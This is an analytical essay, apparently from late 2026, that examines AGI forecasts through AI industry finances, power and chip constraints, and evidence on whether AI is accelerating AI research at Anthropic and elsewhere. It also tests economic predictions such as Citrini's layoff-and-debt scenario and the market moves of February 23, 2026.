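Companies could run out of willing lenders well before they reach any limit set by GDP. In IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*, the economist Jared Bernstein puts the industry's revenue at just under $300 billion a year and thinks it needs $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify the investment. In CBS News's *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*, Stephen Brown of the forecasting firm Capital Economics also estimates that the industry needs $2 trillion, by the early 2030s, and says reaching it "seems very unlikely".

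Revenue has to grow by 46% a year for five years to get from $300 billion in late 2026 to $2 trillion in late 2031. AI companies have been growing much faster. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* put the trend in their revenue at 3x a year, and Anthropic's grew tenfold in 2025. But growth nearly always slows as companies get bigger, so a better comparison may be Amazon's cloud division, which was already very large and still grew by 39% in the latest quarter. Amazon's chief executive expects it to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Sustaining 46% for five years across a whole industry would be extraordinary, but "very unlikely" seems too strong.

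There is also good evidence that customers want more than companies can supply. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, and the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. This doesn't prove that the investments will pay off, since companies may be selling below full cost. Some of the revenue may also come from the suppliers themselves, as when a chipmaker or cloud company invests in an AI company that then buys its products. Bernstein worries that such circular financing would make a bust worse.

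Until recently, the four companies could pay for the investment from the profits of advertising, software and online shopping. Fitzgerald calculates that their free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Bank of America forecasts that investment could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027 and exceed the companies' cash by about $163 billion, as LaC News24 reports in *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Further growth now depends much more on what AI earns and on what lenders think it will earn.

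### Power, chips and data

Aschenbrenner thought power was probably the biggest constraint on supply and proposed natural gas as the solution. He estimated that about 1,200 new wells and $100 billion of power plants would be enough for a 100-gigawatt cluster, and he called the barriers to building in America "entirely self-made". He has been right that power is a constraint, but he underestimated the barriers. The Week's *Data centers* describes shortages of gas turbines and workers, and a large Oracle project in New Mexico that ran into trouble after state regulators blocked its gas pipeline. Goldman Sachs estimates that only half of planned capacity may get built in the near term.

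Local opposition is also growing. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centres in nearly all of them. CBS News reports that economists expect the Democrats' midterm victories to make building slower and more expensive, but not to stop it, and that projects with permits will probably go ahead. Companies can also build elsewhere, so this opposition is more likely to delay capacity than to cap it.

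Very large sites take a long time to build even when nobody objects. xAI built its first Memphis cluster in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives late 2029 or 2030 as the completion date for Meta's Hyperion, a site of more than 1.5 gigawatts. Aschenbrenner's table lists a 10-gigawatt cluster for 2028. OpenAI expects to have that much power by the end of 2027, but spread across many sites, so his forecast now depends on whether companies can split one training run between distant data centres. He called this a key uncertainty.

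Aschenbrenner's figures for 2030 look much too high. The International Energy Agency estimates that all US data centres, including those that don't run AI, used 224 TWh in 2025 and could use 430 TWh in 2030 (reported in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság, *Valóban szárnyal az amerikai gazdaság, vagy csak az AI-beruházások hajtják a növekedést?*, 2026). His largest cluster alone would use 876 TWh. Lower figures would hardly change his date for AGI, because he thinks a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough. The trillion-dollar cluster is mainly for superintelligence.

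Chip supply has been growing fast, but some of the recent gains will be hard to repeat. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown 3.3x a year since 2022. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that raw computing capacity grew 2.6x from mid-2025 to mid-2026, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x. Agent capacity grew faster because running agents depends heavily on memory, which Nvidia's newest chips greatly improved. According to a Russian account of the same research, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the move from the H200 chip to the GB300 multiplied this capacity eightfold per chip, but Epoch AI expects a gain of only about 2.2x from the next generation. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that memory is also getting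 more expensive.

Growth from longer training runs may end even sooner. The time companies spend training each large model has grown by about 1.4x a year, and Epoch AI credits this with about a third of all growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. On current trends, companies will reach that limit around 2027 and will then need more chips to get the same growth.

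Text is the scarcest kind of data. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words) in 2024, and Aschenbrenner estimated that a large public copy of the web contains about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed. He saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall for this reason. Progress hasn't stalled so far, partly because companies now also train models on problems with checkable answers. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that the limit on natural text will still add to the effect of slower growth in computing power.

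### What a slowdown would do to the dates

If AI spending passed 5% of GDP in 2028 and stayed flat from the end of that year, the world's total computing power would still grow, because old chips would keep running and new ones would provide about 30% more for the money each year. The total would grow about sevenfold in five years, or a little under 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.5 before.

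Algorithms might keep improving by half an order of magnitude a year, or progress might slow because researchers test new methods on the same chips. The effect on a forecast depends on how much more effective compute the milestone still needs at the end of 2028.

| OOMs still needed | No slowdown (1 a year) | Spending flat (0.7 a year) | Spending flat, algorithms improve half as fast (0.45 a year) |
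|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | end of 2029 | mid-2030 | spring 2031 |
| 3 | end of 2031 | spring 2033 | autumn 2035 |

If the milestone is close, the slowdown delays it by months, or a little over a year at most. If it is three orders of magnitude away, the delay could be almost four years, and it gets longer with every further order of magnitude.

The leading AI companies could partly offset slower industry growth for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had only 15% to 20% of the computing power in use at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20% and they keep growing a third faster than everyone else, it doubles to about 40% in two and a half years, by mid-2028. Their share could then double only once more, adding 0.3 OOMs. After that, they can't grow faster than the whole industry, and Epoch AI calculates that continuing at 4x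 a year would require world AI investment to more than double every year. It doesn't expect progress to stop at that point, since companies can still do research and train new models with a fixed amount of computing power.

People who expect AGI soon reply that the slowdown would come too late to matter. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 in the spring 2026 update. If he is right, the milestone arrives before spending has to flatten, and automated research may then speed up algorithms enough to make up for slower growth in chips. But this reply works only for forecasts with early dates. Kwa's model has a median of 2032 for automating 99% of AI research, and a slowdown in 2028 would matter a great deal to that forecast.

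Aschenbrenner accepts more of the criticism than his critics usually notice. In an addendum titled "It's this decade or bust", he calls the rise in spending a one-time gain and says that progress will be several times slower after the early 2030s. He argues that AGI is most likely to arrive this decade because nobody knows how many orders of magnitude of effective compute it needs, and the world is passing through more of them now than it will for a long time afterwards. This reasoning is sound if the spending continues until the early 2030s. He also writes that "if this scaleup doesn't get us to AGI in the next 5-10 years ...", so if AGI hasn't arrived when the spending levels off, he should push his remaining forecast back by much more than a year or two.

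A slowdown therefore changes only the later part of a forecast. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 can keep that median, but the remaining 50% should cover a longer period than it would if spending kept growing.

### Why falling share prices prove little

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises the Financial Times. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% on November 5, leaving it about 12% below its October record. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

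Share prices can fall while AI gets better, because they reflect the profits that investors expect, so this fall doesn't necessarily mean that investors think AI progress is ending. Competition may force down the price of AI services, or the chips may cost more than customers will pay. Investors this autumn were worried about cash flow, borrowing and the effect of the midterms on construction. Google's shares fell furthest among the four big spenders, partly because its search business had slowed and its AI answers didn't yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search results.

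The direct evidence from the same weeks suggests the opposite. On November 17, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice the figure from a year earlier, and three days later METR published its shortest doubling time yet.

The fall should change anyone's mind about capability only a little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose such a fall has a 30% chance of happening in any given autumn if AI progress is about to stall, and a 20% chance if it isn't. A reader who had put the chance of a stall at 20% should then raise it to about 27%. Likewise, the years when AI shares were soaring didn't show that AGI was near.

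Capital spending is also poor evidence that executives expect AGI. Fitzgerald found that neither Amazon nor Google mentioned superintelligence when reporting their third-quarter results. Both justified the spending by pointing to cloud customers.

Share prices can still affect capability later, because a company with falling shares finds it harder to raise money for chips. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the biggest data-centre builders to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to invest more. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* found more confidence among customers. None of the 180 senior technology executives it surveyed at large US companies planned to cut their AI budgets, but they answered between May and July, before the shares fell.

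## Test the claim that AI is speeding up AI research

If spending on chips has to slow before the end of the decade, forecasts of very early superintelligence rely on AI doing the research to keep progress fast. Without AI's help, the superhuman AI researcher in the supplement to *AI 2027* would arrive in 2031 instead of mid-2027, and superintelligence would follow some time after that.

The idea that AI could speed up AI research is much older than the memos. In 1965 the mathematician I.J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not, because new ideas could become harder to find or some step in the research might not speed up.

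People now call this process recursive self-improvement, but they mean different things by it. METR (2026) notes that some writers use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no people involved. Anthropic uses the last meaning and says this hasn't happened yet. In the loosest sense, recursive self-improvement began years ago and isn't unusual. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, points out in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron. An author who says that recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore be claiming very little.

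### Four things that "faster" can mean

Suppose AI lets an engineer write a program in one hour instead of ten. The engineer's research as a whole speeds up by less than ten times, because it also includes reading results and deciding what to try next. The company's overall progress speeds up even less, because much of it comes from computing power, which faster engineers don't create. And even if progress is faster this year, it may not speed up further next year.

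Memos often quote a figure for how much AI speeds up coding, then draw a conclusion about the future that requires much more than faster coding. It requires what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, in which better AI is enough to keep speeding up AI progress even if a company adds no more people or chips.

### The limit set by the rest of the work

Take a project with 50 days of coding and 50 days of everything else. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the coding takes 5 days and the project takes 55, so the whole runs 100/55 ≈ 1.8 times faster. If AI did the coding instantly, the project would still take 50 days. The whole can therefore never run more than twice as fast. In general, when AI makes a share p of the work s times faster,

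speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share runs 10x faster | That share becomes instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2x |
| 80% | 3.6x | 5x |
| 95% | 6.9x | 20x |

Past a certain point, the share of the work AI does matters far more than how fast AI does it. The superhuman coder in *AI 2027* makes coding about 100 times faster and research five times faster. Under this formula, coding must have been about 81% of the work before the speedup, unless researchers reorganise their work to take more advantage of faster coding.

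It is hard to predict which parts of AI research will resist automation. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* suggests that AI may not soon be able to negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers. But it also notes that designing new algorithms looked like one of the safer jobs until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began doing it.

The ceiling of two also assumes a fixed ratio of code to other work, but that ratio seems to have changed. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each piece of research needed fixed amounts of code and other work, code output could at most double, however quickly AI wrote it, because people would run out of time for the other work. An eightfold rise suggests that researchers now use much more code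 for each hour of other work.

Economists often model such a case by raising each of the two inputs, code and other work, to the power of its original share of the researcher's time, then multiplying the results. If a researcher who spent half their time coding now produces eight times as much code but no more of anything else, their output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa shows that this factor hardly changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work than the model assumes.

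The weak point is the eightfold growth in code, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. Kwa roughly estimates from an earlier METR trial that AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same job. If so, useful code has grown about 4.4-fold and a researcher's output has roughly doubled. Some of the new code may also do little for research, such as a diagram of a project's tasks that nobody would have bothered to program by hand. Kwa's final estimate for the effect of coding agents alone is about 2.5x, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

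### Experiments need chips

Researchers who work faster with AI still have to test their ideas on a limited number of shared chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, while final training runs took only 10%.

Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to turn faster researchers into faster progress:

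overall speedup = (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If researchers get 2.83 times as much done with the same chips, overall progress runs about 1.8 times faster. To double the pace of progress, they would have to get 3.5 times as much done. This helps explain why Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress, even though Kwa's estimate for its researchers is above two. Tripling the chips, as the industry has been doing about once a year, multiplies the pace by 1.6 on its own.

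The exponents are one person's guess, and the equation's form assumes that research labour can partly make up for a shortage of chips. If the two instead have to be used together, like left and right shoes, AI researchers will soon be waiting for chips to run their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which is true using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

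Scarce chips could also make discoveries less useful. One study that Cunningham and colleagues rely on found that training algorithms improved by about 2.5x a year at the largest scale but only 1.5x at small scale. If the best new methods help mainly in bigger models, automated researchers could discover many of them and gain little until their company has enough chips for a bigger training run.

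### Whether ideas get harder to find

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 12 months. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, they finish it in nine months and the one after in less than seven. The doublings shorten so quickly that, on paper, infinitely many fit into four years. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows. Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

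The same condition can be written as a return to research:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

When AI does all the research, growth accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which puts r at about 1. Other estimates of algorithmic progress that they list would put r above or below 1.

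People still do much of the research, so today's feedback loop is weaker and must meet a stricter condition to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency is worth about 6.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 6.5 points also raise research effort about 2.7-fold, or roughly 15% per point. The actual gain seems smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Anthropic's engineers became four times as productive between those two models, as they reported in a survey, each point added about 9% to their productivity.

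The threshold depends heavily on which estimate of algorithmic progress one uses.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research, r | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 0.8 | about 18% |
| 3x | 1.0 | about 15% |
| 10x | 2.1 | about 7% |

With tenfold progress, a gain of 9% would be enough. But the 9% estimate is probably too high, because people tend to overrate their own productivity and engineers' output is only part of research effort. Applying Greenblatt's exponent for labour lowers it to about 5%, below every threshold in the table. So the conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining seems fairly safe for the period up to mid-2026. It is less certain for the latest models, because the gain per point seems to be rising.

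Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee staying above it, either. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can double the program's speed only once. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples, starting with the low-hanging ones. If this comparison is right, a burst of improvements should follow each new AI model. Nobody knows how many improvements are just beyond the reach of current agents.

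### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence about overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. METR worked on it from August 12 to October 29. According to extracts quoted by thezvi, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and records of spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic staff.

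METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast the company's models improved before and after October 2025. The score has risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

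METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. This range is wider than METR's interval for the slope of one index because it also reflects doubts about whether that index is a good guide. The real acceleration could be smaller, because the index leans towards tasks that are easy to check and Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. It could also be larger, because some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became.

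METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI's use in research, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) both put METR's estimate of AI's share at about 80%, which METR considers very uncertain. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

The 80% applies to the extra speed, not to all of Anthropic's progress. At 1.9x, the extra speed is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the true acceleration is 1.3x, the speedup from AI alone is about 1.2x, and if it is 3x, the speedup from AI alone is 2.6x. Staff told METR that AI has contributed mostly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far.

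Outsiders can check very little of this. METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR admits that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts this drawback in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), because he says publishing the causes of the speedup would show competitors how to go faster. He agrees with many of the conclusions but adds that it's "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

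Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions that METR's team disagreed about the evidence. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because returns diminish and progress depends on computing power, and this counts in the result's favour. The 1.9x figure deserves a fair amount of trust, since it is based on a defined index and roughly fits the figure Anthropic had already published. The 80% figure depends much more on evidence that outsiders cannot see.

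### Other explanations of the same speedup

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that Anthropic's growing spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Naam summarises their analysis as leaving open how much of the gain came from AI. Ball makes this point more specifically in Hyperdimensional, noting that METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but that Anthropic also uses chips to run the AI agents that write code, design experiments and analyse results. All the leading companies have greatly increased that use.

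This partly answers METR and partly restates its finding. If a company spends ten times as much on running AI agents and its research speeds up, then AI caused the speedup and the extra spending paid for it. The disagreement matters because a speedup that depends on spending rising faster every year will weaken when budgets stop growing so fast, but it could continue if each model gets much more research out of the same budget. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, so a second rise of that size is almost certainly impossible.

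Anthropic may also have been catching up. Naam thinks much of its publicly visible acceleration came from starting behind the leaders. Todd (2026) raises the same possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, along with the possibility that Anthropic had simply trained an unusually large model. A company that is behind can adopt methods its rivals have already proved, which lets it improve faster for a while even if nobody's research has sped up. Catching up can't explain continued fast progress once the company leads, as Anthropic now does on several measures. So this objection is stronger for late 2025 than for October 2026, which fits METR's view that other causes mattered more at first.

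Progress has nearly doubled in speed before, when AI could contribute little to research. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A separate Epoch AI analysis finds that three of four measures of progress accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the earlier speedup doesn't explain a further one after October 2025. But another new training method could have had a similar effect.

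Google DeepMind's results seem to count against the claim. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* covers the company's October 2026 report that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

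Both statements can be true. If ideas get harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort to keep progress steady, and AI may now be providing a good part of it. The index would then stay steady even if AI were contributing a lot. Kavukcuoglu may also have been speaking loosely, or something may have changed between the two statements. Either way, the October report is a good reason not to apply Anthropic's figure to the whole industry. OpenAI's published success rates show its agents completing more research tasks, but not how much faster its models improve as a result.

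### Trials against staff surveys

The most rigorous experiment on the subject found a slowdown. In spring 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects, who picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. As Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains, the tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

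The 19% figure is now a poor guide to Anthropic, because the developers were working on mature projects with the tools of early 2025, and some had little practice with AI. They also overestimated their own speed by a factor of about 1.4. That error is more relevant today, because nearly all the later evidence consists of people's estimates of their own speed. If the error were the same size, a reported 4x speedup would really be about 2.8x, though nobody knows whether it has grown or shrunk since.

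METR wanted to run a follow-up trial, but by Kwa's account, developers by 2026 disliked working without AI so much that it couldn't run a proper one. The people and tasks still available for such a trial will tend to be the ones that AI helps least, which biases the result in the opposite direction, toward understating the benefit.

As a cheaper alternative, METR (2026) had an AI judge read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. The judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated speedup on these tasks ranged from about 1.5x to 13x across the seven people. The estimates cover only tasks they chose to give the agent, including some they would never have done by hand, so they are weak evidence of how much AI speeds up a whole week's work.

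Surveys are easier to run than trials but more prone to error. Technical workers in a wider survey by METR (2026) rated the value of their work with AI at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains, with a median answer of 4x in March 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, people using the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure they had given for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. The October figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack. METR treated them as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain in the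 company's.

The wording of the question can also be ambiguous. Someone who claims to be four times as productive might mean that they finish four times as many tasks or, very differently, that they are worth four colleagues working without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long respondents spent answering it. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to discount such answers. In February 2026, when staff reported a median uplift of 2x from Claude Opus 4.6, he estimated on a podcast that coding models made progress 15% to 20% faster overall.

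| Evidence | What it measures | Result | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, spring 2025 | Time taken on randomly assigned tasks | 19% slower | Too low for newer tools and practised users |
| METR's transcripts, January 2026 | Time saved on tasks given to an agent | 1.5x to 13x | Too high for a whole job |
| METR's survey, March 2026 | Value of one's own work | 2x | Probably too high |
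| Anthropic's staff survey, March 2026 | One's own output | 4x | Too high |
| Anthropic's code count, spring 2026 | Code merged per person | 8x | Too high as a measure of research |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | One's own productivity | 12x | Much too high |
| METR's assessment, October 2026 | Speed of the company's progress | 1.9x, from all causes | Could be either |

We can compare the bottom two rows using Greenblatt's formula. If researchers got 12 times as much done, overall progress would be 3.9 times as fast with the same chips, well above the 3x that METR considers possible. The 1.7x that METR's estimates imply for AI would require researchers to get about 2.7 times as much done, which is close to the 2.5x Kwa reached from different data. The agreement is rough, partly because METR's baseline already included some AI help, but it suggests that 12x is far too high and that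 "no effect" is no longer believable.

### A faster year and a continuing acceleration

A reader can reasonably conclude that AI made Anthropic's progress between 1.2 and 2.6 times as fast in October 2026, with 1.7 a fair central guess. This strongly supports the memos' claim that AI contributes to its own development, but not the claim that AI now builds itself. People still choose most of the problems, and Ball rightly asks who specifies METR's "well-specified tasks."

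It also doesn't show whether the acceleration will continue. A rise in speed from one year to the next could be the start of runaway growth or a single step up to a new steady pace. The measurements so far are consistent with Anthropic returning to its old pace, keeping its present doubled pace, or doubling its pace again every year. From November 2026 to the end of 2028, those paths would produce about two, four and ten years' worth of progress at the old pace, respectively.

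METR does worry about the fastest of these. It found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data that would stop further progress within 12 months, and it sees a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident that it found them all. thezvi goes further and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes AI will automate the remaining human work as quickly as it automated coding, which matters because, by Amdahl's law, the remaining work limits the overall speedup.

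Even a large acceleration might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to speed up first in areas where a program can check the answer, such as software and mathematics. AI's judgment, which AI research also requires, might lag behind.

Before METR had measured any of this, its *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, how likely a threefold acceleration was by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both numbers should probably be higher now that one company seems to be going about twice as fast, and several forecasters have since moved their own dates earlier.

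Companies could narrow the uncertainty without giving away their methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Outsiders could use the first two figures to estimate the return to research directly. A rapid rise in Anthropic's index would also be much stronger evidence if it continued after the company's spending on agents levelled off.

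## Test the economic predictions separately

Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is relevant to how soon AI could do most office work, but it isn't enough to predict what would then happen to jobs, share prices or economic growth. A reader can accept every capability claim in a memo and still reject its economic predictions, because those also depend on how quickly firms change and who receives the money they save.

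Explosive growth, for example, doesn't follow from capable AI alone. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas explains Hulten's theorem, which economists often start from. It says that a cheaper input raises total output roughly in proportion to that input's share of costs. If the labour in some sector accounts for 10% of GDP and AI makes it free, GDP rises by about 10%. Over ten years that is roughly one extra percentage point of growth a year, a very large gain but not explosive growth. The theorem is only reliable for small changes and leaves out AI that speeds up research, so it can't rule out explosive growth, but anyone who predicts explosive growth has to supply a further argument.

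Predicting mass unemployment requires the extra assumption that displaced workers find no other work. Predicting a crash also requires assuming that nobody else spends the money those workers used to earn. The Citrini memo relies on both assumptions and spells out enough of the steps for a reader to check them.

### Citrini's loop from layoffs to bad loans

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), the fictional market note inside the memo, begins with companies laying off office workers from early 2026. Profit margins widen, and the S&P 500 approaches 8,000 by October. The companies spend the savings on more AI, which lets them lay off more people. The laid-off workers spend less, so firms that sell to consumers earn less and buy more AI to protect their margins. Citrini calls this a feedback loop "with no natural brake".

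In Citrini's scenario, the official statistics look excellent for a while because output is still rising. Citrini calls this "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but doesn't reach households as income. Labour's share of GDP falls from 56% in 2024 to 46% in 2028, after taking fifty years to fall from 64% to 56%. By the second quarter of 2027, real GDP has shrunk for two quarters in a row.

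The loop is powerful because the people losing their jobs are big spenders. Citrini attributes about 65% of US consumer spending to the top fifth of earners. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) models a very similar loop and gives a range of 47% to 65% for the same group, so Citrini uses the top of that range.

The memo's estimate of lost spending doesn't follow from its other numbers. Citrini writes that white-collar workers drive about 75% of discretionary spending, and that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts that spending by 3% to 4%. But if 2% of those workers, with average spending for the group, stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by 2% of 75%, or 1.5%. It would fall by 3% to 4% only if people who still have jobs also cut back, or if the layoffs hit unusually big spenders.

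Job losses may instead fall on people who spend less. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), forecasts that more than 70% of declining employment will be in the bottom two fifths of the wage scale, mainly in office support, retail and logistics. If this is right, each lost job reduces spending by much less than in Citrini's story.

The story then moves on to debt. Private lenders have more than $2.5 trillion invested, much of it in software companies whose revenue is disappearing. Some of these lenders belong to groups that also own life insurers, so the losses reach ordinary people's savings. By June 2028, San Francisco house prices have fallen 11% in a year, and Citrini asks whether even borrowers with excellent credit will keep up their payments in the $13 trillion mortgage market. Unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak,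 but that peak is also fictional. The fall is about 27% from the index's actual close on February 23, 2026.

The software loans are too small to cause a full financial crisis on their own. In the memo, large private lenders put their software exposure at 7% to 13% of assets. If that range held for the whole $2.5 trillion and lenders lost half of what they had lent to software companies, the loss would be about $90 billion to $160 billion, less than 0.5% of US GDP. A full crisis therefore depends on the mortgages, and the memo ends before borrowers default on them in large numbers.

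### What moved shares on February 23

The memo came out on a Sunday. The next day, the Dow Jones fell 821 points, or 1.7%, and the S&P 500 fell 1%. The Associated Press report, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), did not mention Citrini. President Trump had raised his new worldwide tariff from 10% to 15% over the weekend. Investors were also selling cybersecurity companies because of a new Anthropic tool that looks for security flaws, and CrowdStrike fell 9.8%. Fortune (2026), however, attributed a 3.82% fall in software shares "in large part" to the memo.

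Individual companies are more informative than the indexes, because some had other bad news that day. IBM fell 13%, its worst day since the dot-com crash. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* links this to news that Claude could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language still important to IBM's customers. It links falls of 7.2% at American Express and 8.8% at Capital One to fears that AI would reduce spending by high earners. Citrini's memo makes that argument and names both companies as victims. KKR, a private equity firm that also appears in the memo, fell 8.9%, but investors were already nervous about such firms because the lender Blue Owl had restricted withdrawals.

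A rough calculation shows how much this matters for the Dow's 821-point fall. A one-dollar change in any member company's share price moves the Dow by about six points. IBM fell $34 and American Express fell $25, so they contributed about 200 and 150 points. IBM's fall has another good explanation, while American Express's fits the memo well.

The memo probably moved the share prices of payment and delivery companies and added to a software selloff that had already begun. For the market as a whole, the evidence supports little more than Krugman's statement that the memo "may have played a role".

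The selloff also doesn't show that informed people agreed with the forecast. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports a survey in which finance experts assumed that AI would bring a productivity boom in services within five years and judged whether this would substantially reduce the share prices of firms with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed.

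### Citadel's rebuttal and the missing brake

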